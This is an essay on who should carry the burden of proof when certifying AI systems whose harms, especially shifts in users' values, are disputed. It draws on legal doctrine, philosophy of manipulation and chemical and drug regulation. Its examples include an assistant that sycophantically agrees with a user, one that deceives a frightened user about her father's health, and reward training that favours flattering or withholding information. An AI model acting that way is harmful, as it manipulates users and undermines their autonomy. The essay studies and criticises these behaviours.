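# Who Bears the Burden of Proof When It Is Unsettled What Counts as Harm from AI

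## What a burden of proof does, and why an unsettled criterion makes it matter more

A burden of proof is a rule about who must produce evidence in a dispute, and who loses if the dispute stays undecided. Courts need this rule because a judge has to decide a case even when nobody can establish what happened. Certifiers of AI systems, whether public regulators or private auditors, are in much the same position. They have to approve a system, refuse it or approve it with conditions, usually before anyone knows much about how it affects its users.

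The choice gets harder when people also disagree about which effects would be harmful. A certifier judges a system against a criterion that states what counts as harm. Few people would dispute that a pacemaker harms its owner if it stops without warning. But if an AI assistant gradually changes its users' moral views, some people will call the change a harm and others will call it moral growth.

### The parts of a burden

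The phrase "burden of proof" covers two easily confused duties, which the US Supreme Court distinguished in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). A party with the burden of production must present enough evidence for a judge to consider the question. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince the judge, and loses if the evidence is closely balanced. A separate rule, the standard of proof, sets how convincing the evidence must be. Most civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Every such arrangement also has a default, which is the result if nobody proves anything.

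A dispute over a used car has all of these parts. Froukje Faber bought the car from a Dutch garage in May 2008. Four months later it caught fire on the road and burned out, and it was scrapped before any engineer could look for the cause. The question was whether the fault was already there when she bought it. In *Judgment in Case C-497/13 Froukje Faber v Autobedrijf Hazet Ochten BV* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Faber had to prove that the car was defective, meaning that it was not what the contract promised or not fit for normal use, and that the defect came to light within six months of delivery. She did not have to prove what caused it. Once she had proved those two things, the Dutch court had to assume that the defect existed at delivery, unless the garage proved that something done or left undone afterwards had caused it.

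Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption, which means that once one side has shown certain facts, the court takes a conclusion as true until the other side disproves it. Faber had to produce evidence of the defect and its timing. The garage carried the burden of persuasion about the defect's origin, and would lose on that point if the origin stayed unknown. Because the car was gone, that default was likely to matter a good deal, although the Court of Justice left the final result to the Dutch judges.

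Legislators can adjust a presumption like this one. The current law, *Directive (EU) 2019/771 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), extends the period from six months to a year, lets member states choose two years, and makes an exception where the presumption does not fit the nature of the goods or of the fault.

A presumption can also gradually replace the question it was meant to help answer. When cars were new, an injured person who sued a driver in the United States had to prove that the driver had been careless. Officials then began posting recommended speeds at dangerous bends. *Burdens of Proof, Uncertainty, and Ambiguity in Modern Legal Discourse* (Allan, 1994) traces how courts treated drivers who ignored the signs. At first, these drivers only had to produce some evidence that they had driven carefully. Later, they had to convince the court that they had. Eventually,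 no evidence of careful driving could help them. The posted speed began as a proxy, an observable fact that stands in for something people cannot observe or cannot agree on, and became the criterion. A score on an AI safety test could likewise change from a warning sign to the definition of harm without anyone having argued for that definition.

How often does the burden actually change a result? It did in *Schaffer v. Weast*. Brian Schaffer's parents thought that a Maryland school district had offered their son, who had learning disabilities, an inadequate education plan, and they wanted the district to pay for a private school. An administrative judge heard three days of evidence, found it close, and ruled for the district because the parents carried the burden of persuasion. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The administrative judge reconsidered, found the evidence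 evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. (The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the party seeking relief, so the parents lost after all.)

The justices expected such ties to be rare, and they are probably right under the ordinary civil standard. If the question is whether a claim is more likely true than not, the burden of persuasion matters only when the judge's estimate is exactly 50 percent. Allan argues that the burden of production matters more often, because it determines the result whenever neither side has good evidence. If one party has to produce evidence of some fact and nobody has any, that party loses. Moving the burden of persuasion to the opponent would not help, because the case would end before the judge considered whether the claim was true.

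A stricter standard also makes the outcome depend on the burden of persuasion in more cases. Suppose a certifier must be 80 percent sure, whichever side has to convince it. If objectors carry the burden, the certifier approves the system unless the probability of harm reaches 80 percent. If the developer carries it, the certifier approves only when that probability is 20 percent or lower. For every estimate between 20 and 80 percent, the result depends on who carries the burden. How strict the standard should be depends on how bad it would be to approve a harmful system and how bad it would be to reject a safe one.

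### Doubt about facts and doubt about the criterion

All of this assumes that the parties agree on what has to be proved, and often they do not. After a river rises, people can agree exactly where the water is and still disagree about whether it is a hazard, because a rice grower may want the same water that ruins a neighbour's wheat. *What defines a flood* separates uncertainty about what is the case from uncertainty about what should be the case, and better gauges reduce only the first.

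Factual doubt about an AI system is doubt about whether it causes a given change in its users. Even when that is settled, people can doubt the criterion, meaning whether the change counts as a harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends that the builders of AI safety tests borrow an engineering procedure in which they first define a word like "harm" in terms of something observable and then estimate how likely that is. Defining harm this way is fairly easy for a toxic gas, but when the change is in someone's values, most of the disagreement is about the definition.

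Courts offer little guidance here because they mostly reserve burdens of proof for questions of fact. Breyer (2011) stressed this limit in *Microsoft Corp. v. i4i Ltd. Partnership*, a patent case. Someone challenging a patent needs "clear and convincing" evidence of facts such as the date a product was first sold, but that standard doesn't apply to the legal question of whether those facts make an invention "novel". The legal scholar Gary Lawson, in *Linguistics and Legal Epistemology*, finds that American law, with few exceptions, doesn't specify how convincing an argument about a law's meaning must be, or who loses if no reading is convincing enough.

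The gap does limited damage in court, because a judge has the authority to pick a reading. It can also be filled. Schaerer, a practising lawyer, proposes that judges use burdens of proof as rules of thumb for legal questions, with a higher standard for constitutional law than for ordinary statutes. Legislators also sometimes assign a burden on a question of judgement. Under Directive (EU) 2019/771, a buyer cannot cancel a sale over a minor defect, but the seller has to prove that the defect is minor. So it is coherent to make someone carry the burden on a criterion. The need to do so is greater in AI certification, because nobody has a judge's settled authority to say which changes in a person's values are bad.

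Testing may also be unable to settle which of the two readings is right, because there may be no uniquely right answer to find. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) treats uncertainty as the rational response to persistent disagreement about norms, and extends that uncertainty to whether such an answer exists.

### Value corruption

The main example of a disputed harm from AI is value corruption, which is a change in a person's values, caused by an AI system, that is wrongful or bad for the person. People disagree about what makes such a change wrongful or bad. The computer engineer Wei Dai described two forms of the worry in 2018.

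In the unintended form, an AI system is trying to help. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to hold up any better. An AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up, or offer them pleasures that part of their motivation cannot resist, like stronger versions of today's video games and social media. A system that searches for whatever a person most likes could end up finding that person's weak spots. If asked, it might also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai granted that new technologies would cause some of this without AI, but expected AI to make it much worse.

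In the intentional form, someone uses an AI to shift other people's values in a direction that benefits the user. Dai thought attackers would have the advantage. An attacker can easily check whether the target has adopted the desired view, but a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information or honest discussion, and nobody knows how to specify that difference. Cutting people off from outside influence would protect them, but it would also hinder their moral growth.

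One reply to Dai was that one ethical system's corruption is another's improvement. Someone who takes this view can accept that AI systems will change what people value, even on a large scale, and still deny that the change is corruption. People may agree about extreme cases, but that does not settle the others. *Safe-by-Design* makes a similar point about synthetic biology, where a new virus for use in terrorism is plainly unacceptable but it is unclear how designers should weigh safety against privacy, fairness and other values.

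### A user and her ageing parents

In an invented case, a woman talks with an AI assistant most evenings for six months about her work, her money and her family. At the start, she believes a daughter should take in a parent who can no longer live alone. By the end, she thinks regular visits and a share of the bills are enough. She is content with the change and says she has thought it through. Her brother says the assistant has talked her out of a duty.

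The assistant is now up for certification, and the evidence is poor. In a survey, heavy users were somewhat more likely than other people to have loosened their views about what people owe their ageing parents, but they also tend to live further from their own parents. In the woman's conversations, the assistant never urged her to do less, but it tended to agree with whatever she had said last. About half the people who read the conversations think she was working out what she believes, and the other half think the assistant flattered her out of an obligation.

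If objectors carry the burden of persuasion, they have to show that the assistant changed its users' values and that the change is a harm. They cannot show the first because the survey does not separate the effect of the assistant from the effect of distance, and they cannot show the second because the readers are split on whether the change is a harm. The certifier therefore approves the assistant. If the developer carries the burden, it has to show that there was no such effect or that the effect is harmless. It cannot show either, for the same reasons, so the certifier refuses approval, even though the assistant, the woman and the evidence are the same in both cases.

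Suppose a trial randomly assigns thousands of volunteers to spend six months with or without the assistant, and those with it loosen their views far more often. (If the trial had convincingly shown no effect, the dispute would be over, whoever carried the burden.) The result removes the factual doubt, but the brother still thinks that the assistant is wearing away something important, the woman still thinks that she has shed guilt she had no reason to feel, and the certifier's decision still depends on who carries the burden. Further data might help a little. For instance, if many users came to regret the change, some people, though not all, would count that as a sign of harm.

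The burden of proof matters more when the criterion for harm is unsettled. The burden determines what happens while doubt remains. Better evidence can resolve doubt about the facts, but it may never resolve doubt about the criterion, so the default can stand indefinitely. Approval with conditions softens the default but doesn't avoid the problem, because whoever writes the conditions needs some idea of the harm they are meant to prevent.

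The outcome can also depend on whether the certifier judges causation and harm separately or together. Allan describes a puzzle about civil trials that applies here. Suppose objectors carry the burden, and the certifier thinks it 60 percent likely that the assistant caused the change and, independently, 60 percent likely that the change is a harm. Each claim meets a more-likely-than-not standard, but the probability that both are true is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. A certifier who judges the claims separately will therefore refuse the assistant, while one who judges them together will approve it. The calculation also assumes that a claim like "this change is a harm" can have a probability.

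Courts usually expect the party asking for a change to justify it, but that rule doesn't settle who should carry the burden here, because both sides may be asking for one. A developer may want a certificate, and an objector may want to withdraw an assistant that millions of people already use. There are four competing views. The first is that developers must show that a system is safe before they release it. The second is that those who want to restrict a system must show harm. The third is a compromise that moves the burden to the developer once someone has shown specified warning signs. The fourth requires developers to defend the criterion as well as the evidence that their system meets it. Supporters of these views disagree about whether anyone can produce the evidence, whether it is worse to allow a harmful system or restrict a safe one, and who should decide what counts as harm.

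## What would count as corrupting someone's values

A change in someone's values is not a harm just because an AI system caused it, since teachers, friends and books change people's values too. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that nobody would be autonomous if autonomy required people to be the ultimate source of their own values. Autonomy requires only that people can assess their values critically.

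*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants talked to a chatbot meant to make their moral judgments stricter, and others to one meant to make them more lenient. Their judgments shifted for at least 14 days. The paper calls such influence alarming, but the measurements show only that people's judgments changed. Someone who thinks the participants were already too harsh might welcome the lenient chatbot and object to the strict one.

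The four main ways to tell corruption from ordinary change are to ask whether the person would have objected beforehand, whether she endorses the change afterwards, whether manipulation caused it, and whether her new values are worse by some objective standard. A certifier would need a different test for each.

### Asking the earlier self

On the earlier-self account, an AI system corrupts a person's values if she would have objected to the change before it happened. This account is attractive because the system has not yet had a chance to influence her earlier self. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries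 about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her earlier self.

A certifier could apply this test by telling new users how a system had changed previous users' values and asking whether they would accept the same change.

But people also object in advance to changes that turn out well. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) lists the Apostle Paul's conversion on the road to Damascus among the experiences that radically alter a person. Paul had persecuted Christians and would presumably have been appalled to learn that he would become one, yet few people would say that the conversion corrupted him. A person may also know too little beforehand to judge a change. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who has never tasted durian cannot learn what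 it is like from being told that it smells like dead rats. Falling in love is even harder to judge in advance, because it also changes what a person wants.

A person can also approve in advance of a change that goes badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. An assistant that served only Derek's original wishes would keep him writing poetry anyway.

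Deferring to the earlier self can also freeze people's values, a problem that Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Suppose Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot, and the chatbot learns what he wants at that point. It will encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, because the chatbot may have kept his values from changing.

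A softer rule would limit how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing a user's preferences with those the user would have developed under some baseline, and capping both the total difference and the difference at each step. But the right baseline depends on the context (for an AI tutor, it might be a human tutor), and whoever picks it also decides how much change counts as normal.

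### Asking the later self

Under the later-self account, the test is whether the person endorses the change on reflection. She has lived with her new values and may know things that her earlier self did not. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin based theories of autonomy on higher-order desires, or desires about what to desire. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't, for instance, does not endorse her craving. Quante (2012) explains in *Autonomous by default* that John Christman later extended these theories to cover how a person came by her desires.

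In *History and Personal Autonomy*, Mele (1993) quotes Christman's conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. She must either not have resisted the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or be someone who would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. A certifier could base an interview on these conditions. Some weeks after people stop using an assistant, an interviewer would show them how their views had changed and what the assistant had said along the way, and ask whether they minded.

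The standard counterexample is a person whose indoctrination worked so well that she endorses it. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that higher-order desires can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination can produce them too. Christman's self-reflection condition would exclude some of these cases, but someone would then have to decide which influences inhibit reflection.

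Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that if we ask what a person would want with full information, no pressure and plenty of time, those requirements are themselves meta-preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have. Some people instead feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional.

Life-changing decisions raise a further problem. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, point out that people might be happy with such a decision whichever way it went. Someone who is glad to have had children might have been just as glad not to have them. In that case, either outcome would pass the interview.

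### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Suppose a certifier knew exactly what a person's earlier and later selves wanted. Carroll and colleagues argue that this still might not settle which influence is acceptable. They start from a standard model in machine learning, the Markov decision process, in which an AI system takes a series of actions and tries to collect as much reward as possible. A fixed reward function gives the score for each action. They replace this with a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, in which the reward function can change:

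M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Here S is the set of possible states of the world and A is the set of actions open to the AI. Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, which include anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. T gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action. R_θ is the person's reward function when she is in cognitive state θ. The AI's actions can therefore change the cognitive state, and with it the reward function, of the person whose rewards it is trying to increase.

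In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state or leaves him there. In his natural state, Bob scores conspiracy content at −100 and doing nothing at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores them at +100 and −100. Each version of Bob also has views about what the AI should do when he is the other version.

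These are the totals over three steps, if Bob starts in his natural state:

| Policy | Natural Bob's scores | Conspiracy-theorist Bob's scores | Scores of whichever Bob exists at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | +30 | −300 | +30 |
| Always show conspiracies | −300 | +300 | +100 |

Under natural Bob's reward function, the best policy is never to show conspiracy content, because each step with it loses 110 points compared with doing nothing, while under conspiracy-theorist Bob's, the best policy is always to show it, because each step without it loses 200 points. No policy is best under both reward functions, so the paper calls the case "normatively ambiguous." If the system instead uses the reward function of whichever Bob exists at each step, it loses 100 points by converting him and then gains 100 at every later step, so converting him gives a higher total than not converting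 him over three or more steps.

Carroll and colleagues then compared eight possible objectives for an AI system that differ on whose scores should count. The table gives the best policy under each objective for Bob and for Derek, the reluctant poet.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Show conspiracies | Leave him alone |
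| Final reward | The person at the end | Show conspiracies | Encourage poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Encourage poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have developed without the AI | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how his reward function develops | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
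| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone, unless he is now a conspiracy theorist | Encourage poetry |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen in advance | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, none of whom may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

The last objective, ParetoUD, first discards any policy that some version of the person scores below inaction. It then picks a remaining policy that cannot be made better for one version without being made worse for another. For Bob, only inaction remains after the first step. Constrained real-time reward also avoids bad influence on Bob and Derek by leaving them alone. But people often use a tutor or a therapy chatbot because they want to change. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either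 risk undesirable influence or are so cautious that inaction is often the only acceptable policy.

They also suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward. People rate a response after reading it, so the training can reward flattering them or hiding information from them. Making a system plan only a short way ahead would rule out slow manipulation, but it wouldn't stop clickbait, which works immediately.

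Carroll and colleagues made up the numbers in these examples, so the examples show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Adding scores across time also assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Bob, which is debatable. Without that assumption, there is even less reason to trust the total.

A variation on the example matters more for certification. When Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energised she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues gave this case the same numbers as Bob's, so the two are mathematically identical. Yet someone could reasonably think that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone. A rule based only on the states, actions and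 scores has to treat the two cases alike, so it would then get one of them wrong.

One reply is that the model must have left out whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues answer that, in practice, nobody could measure and include everything relevant. That is a serious problem for a designer who wants a single objective for every situation. A certifier is less constrained, because it can also examine how the system changed Bob's mind and what he now believes.

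### Asking how the change came about

On the process account, a change is corrupting if the system caused it through manipulation. This explains why lying to someone seems wrong even if she likes the result, and why a good argument does not corrupt her even if it overturns her beliefs. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most of their definitions into three groups.

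Some philosophers think that manipulation bypasses reason. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, similarly argues that people lose autonomy when covert influences shape what they want. But nagging and guilt trips are easy to notice, and most people would call them manipulative. A broader definition covering every non-rational influence would include graphic warnings about smoking, and even dressing up for a job interview.

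Others see manipulation as tricking someone into a false belief or an unwarranted emotion, as Iago does to Othello. This view leaves out peer pressure. A third group treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which leaves out plain deception. Joel Rudinow combined the ideas in 1978 by defining manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers more cases, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition is possible. Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for legal purposes if it covers the forms that governments should regulate.

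Many of these definitions also require an intention to manipulate, which an AI assistant may not have. Michael Klenk's definition is easier to apply. He thinks a manipulator influences people negligently, without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. A developer that trains an assistant to win users' approval could fit this description, whatever the assistant intends.

Despite the disagreement, this account may be the easiest to test, because a certifier can read conversations. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI assistants support human agency, includes a scoring guide for value manipulation. An assistant loses five points for directly pressuring a user to change a stated value and four for telling the user to act against it. It loses three points each for making moral judgments that could contradict the value and for steering the user away from it with subtle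 tactics such as unsolicited counterarguments. That last penalty is debatable, since a good friend might offer an unsolicited counterargument.

Users' own wishes could help determine which changes to their values count as corruption. Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation, and stress that people have preferences about how their preferences form. They argue that people have good reason to want methods that are not manipulative, serve their interests and help them towards their own goals. But they leave the question of when a change is permissible to future research. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. This was among the traits respondents disliked most, though most did not object to it. Some of those who objected wanted to make their own decisions,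 and others worried about bias.

There are counterexamples in both directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into keeping her resolution may have done something regrettable, but he has hardly corrupted her values. An AI system could also openly offer the persuasive but mistaken moral arguments that worry Wei Dai, and someone could end up with terrible values even though nobody hid anything or applied pressure.

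### Judging the new values themselves

Under the objective-standard account, a change corrupts someone's values if the new values are worse, even if the person is happy with them. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, examines a version based on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's work. Nussbaum met women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or bus services and did not think this was bad, because they had never known anything else. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive because people have adjusted what they want to what they can get.

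Some adjustments are good, however. A child who wants to fly like a bird is better off giving up the wish. Nussbaum thinks we need a theory of which central goods people have a right to expect in order to tell good adjustments from bad ones. A certifier could publish a list of such goods and check whether a system's users come to care less about them. This check could identify a harm even when users are content and nobody has deceived them.

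The main objection is that reasonable people may reject items on the list. Terlazzo says a government could disrespect these people in two ways. It could force them to live by the list, which Nussbaum avoids by asking governments only to provide opportunities that people may decline. But even without force, a government that adopts an official list refuses to recognise some people's values as worth having. Nussbaum later rejected the idea that the state should promote one view of the good life, although Terlazzo argues that her treatment of adaptive preferences still depends on it. A certifier would face the same objection if it refused to certify a system because the system's users had become more religious or less religious.

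### What each account implies about the ageing parents

The accounts give different verdicts on the woman who came to think that she need not take in an ageing parent.

| Account | Did the assistant corrupt her values? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | Probably | Telling her earlier self the reasons as well as the outcome |
| Later self | Probably not | Evidence that the assistant's agreement weakened her reflection |
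| Process | Depends on the definition of manipulation | Evidence of deception or pressure |
| Objective standard | Depends on the standard | Agreement on what adult children owe their parents |

If someone had told her at the start that she would stop believing in this duty within six months, she would probably have objected. She now endorses the change, but her endorsement is less convincing because the assistant tended to agree with her, so she may have had little to test her thinking against.

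Whether that habit counts as manipulation also depends on the definition. It looks manipulative on Klenk's, since agreeing with everything shows no concern for whether she has good reasons. But it involved no obvious deception or pressure. *HumanAgencyBench* penalises an assistant for pushing a user to give up a value, telling her to act against it, criticising it or steering her away from it, and none of these penalties clearly applies. Such a test can miss an assistant that agrees too readily, because it is designed to catch assistants that argue with users' values.

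An objective standard only restates the family's argument. Her brother would include a duty to take in one's parents, and she would not.

The choice of test can therefore decide the case before anyone presents evidence. Developers have reason to prefer the later-self test, because a system that changes people's values may also leave them satisfied with the change. Objectors have reason to prefer the earlier-self test, because people tend to object to losing values they hold.

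### Where the accounts agree

Now suppose that the woman's father has just had a stroke, and she is frightened and exhausted. Night after night, the assistant falsely tells her that moving in with a daughter would shorten his life, until she gives up the idea.

Her earlier self would object, and her later self would probably disown the change once she learned the truth. The assistant both deceived her and exploited a weakness, and either is enough to meet Rudinow's definition. An objective standard that gives weight to practical reasoning, such as Nussbaum's, would also count against the assistant, even if regular visits turned out to be sensible. Courts have long applied a doctrine of undue influence to some similar abuses between people.

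Manipulation sometimes seems justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But such emergencies are far from the ordinary use of an AI assistant, so a certifier could reasonably presume that deceiving users or exploiting a crisis is harmful without first choosing among the accounts. The criterion would remain in dispute for honest, gentle assistants whose users slowly come to want different things.

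## The view that developers must show safety first

On this view, an AI system stays off the market until its developer has convinced the certifier that it is safe. The developer carries the burdens of both production and persuasion. Because the evidence is so poor, the assistant in the ageing-parents example would not get its certificate. Supporters think this is the right result because the company chose to sell something that talks to people about their families. They say it should either find out how those conversations affect people or keep the product off the market.

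Part of the case is about fairness. A developer profits from a risky product, while other people suffer much of the harm if it goes wrong, so it seems reasonable that the developer should pay to show that the risk is acceptable.

Another part of the argument is about who holds the information. In 1995, after France announced new underground nuclear tests in the Pacific, New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen a case from the 1970s. Most of the judges declined because the old case had concerned tests in the atmosphere. Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented, pointing out that a country complaining of irreversible environmental damage may be unable to prove it because the country causing the damage holds most of the relevant information. He thought the law could not protect the environment without some principle to make up for this, and that the precautionary principle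 had developed to do so.

An AI developer is in a similar position to France. It has the conversation logs and the training records, and it can run a trial that gives different versions of an assistant to different users. The brother in the example has his sister's word and perhaps some screenshots. But this is mainly an argument about the burden of production, and a good reason to make the developer hand over its logs and run the trial. Once it has done so, everyone has the same information, and the argument no longer shows who should lose if the results are inconclusive. The developer also has no private knowledge of whether a daughter ought to take in her parents.

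Supporters also stress that some harms are irreversible. If a certifier waits for proof that a chemical causes birth defects, that proof will come only after children have been injured. Changes in values may also be hard to reverse, because people who have changed their minds usually don't want their old values back.

### Acting early and reversing the burden

People often defend this view by appealing to the precautionary principle, but the name covers quite different rules. Governments adopted the best-known version in 1992, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. It bars them from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Principle 15 doesn't require anyone to prove that an activity is safe.

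The Wingspread Statement of 1998, written by a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners, called for precautionary measures even where cause and effect were not fully established. It also said that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof.

Argentina argued before the International Court of Justice that a precautionary approach required Uruguay to prove that a pulp mill on their shared river would do no significant damage. In 2010, the Court accepted that such an approach might help in interpreting the treaty between the two countries, but held that it did not reverse the burden of proof.

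Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. They argue that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to address the possibility that AI will cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely that is. But a state could meet this duty by inspecting AI laboratories while still requiring its own officials to prove that a particular system is dangerous.

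In the ageing-parents example, a Rio-style rule would let the certifier require warnings or long-term monitoring before anyone had proved harm, while a Wingspread-style rule would make the certifier refuse to certify the assistant.

### Chemicals: "no data, no market"

The European Union adopted its main chemicals law, REACH, in 2006. Under the older rules, companies could keep selling the roughly 100,000 substances that were already on the market in 1981, and public authorities had to assess the risks. The authorities had selected only about 140 of those substances for priority assessment. Under the slogan "no data, no market," REACH moved most of the work of assessing risks to industry.

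A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. The registration describes the substance's properties and uses, and the testing requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. From 10 tonnes, a company with a hazardous substance generally has to estimate a level of exposure that should not harm people and show that real exposure stays below it. Toxicologists usually estimate this level by dividing the highest dose that did not harm animals by safety factors. For example, if rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, dividing by 10 for differences between rats and people, and by another 10 for differences among people, gives a limit of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

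The agency then checks that the dossier is complete, but does not yet assess the quality of the studies. The company can go ahead if the agency raises no objection within three weeks. For most chemicals, then, REACH imposes little more than a burden of production before sale.

REACH imposes a burden of persuasion on companies for some substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer. Once the EU has put a substance on its authorisation list, companies must stop using it by a set date unless the European Commission authorises a particular use. An applicant must show either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and there is no suitable alternative. But under REACH's separate procedure for restricting chemicals, the authorities have to show that the risk is unacceptable. So Europe's best-known "safety first" law imposes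 this burden on companies only for a limited list of substances.

The legislators wrote the required tests into the law's annexes, including tests for genetic damage, harm to reproduction and toxicity to fish. Companies can dispute whether a substance causes tumours, but everyone agrees that tumours are harmful.

European law has run into trouble when the endpoint was less clear. Some chemicals interfere with hormones, and scientists disagreed about when such interference counts as harmful, though everyone in the dispute agreed that infertility and cancer were bad. A separate EU law, on products such as disinfectants and insect repellents, required the Commission to set criteria for these chemicals by December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court ruled in 2015 that the delay was unlawful. The Commission did not set the criteria until 2017.

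### Drugs: from silence as approval to silence as refusal

US drug law shows how much the default matters when a regulator has not made a decision. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. Congress responded the next year by requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. But a manufacturer could start selling if the FDA did not object, normally within 60 days. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. In 1962, Congress changed the default by requiring companies to wait for the FDA's approval. It also required evidence that drugs work.

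A company now begins with laboratory and animal studies. It sends the results to the FDA and may start human trials after 30 days unless the agency stops it, so the default at this stage still favours the company. It first gives the drug to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to look for side effects and find a tolerable dose. It then tests the drug on a few hundred patients, and finally on several hundred to several thousand.

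The application to sell a drug must include adequate tests of safety and "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. In a typical trial, this means a difference as large as the one observed would arise less than 5 percent of the time if the drug did nothing. The FDA can refuse an application because it has too little information to tell whether the drug is safe. It still approves some drugs that cause harm, such as cancer drugs with severe side effects, because the benefits to patients outweigh the harm.

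The company usually proposes the endpoint, which is the outcome that its trial will measure, and the FDA decides whether to accept it. Sometimes the endpoint is a proxy. Doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to heart attack patients because the drugs suppress irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death after a heart attack. When researchers compared the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. Researchers could discover that the proxy was misleading because everyone agreed that the drugs were supposed to prevent deaths. If a certifier chose a bad proxy for value corruption, there might be no agreed outcome to check it against.

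### Proposals for AI

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose similar rules for advanced AI. Regulators would choose the risk categories and set a limit for each, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 10,000 for large increases in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The proposal draws partly on nuclear regulation, which requires a reactor's designers to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

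Unlike the reactor figure, the AI figures have no unit of time. A limit of 1 in 100,000 could apply to each model, each year or all AI development combined, and these rules would allow very different amounts of total risk. If 1,000 models each carried an independent risk of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 percent.

The law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose a licensing system in which high-risk AI is unlawful by default. Before release, a developer would have to show, among other things, that its system is not discriminatory, inaccurate or manipulative. This requirement comes closer to covering value corruption than anything in chemicals or drug law. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, so a developer could not know what it had to disprove until the licensing agency chose a definition.

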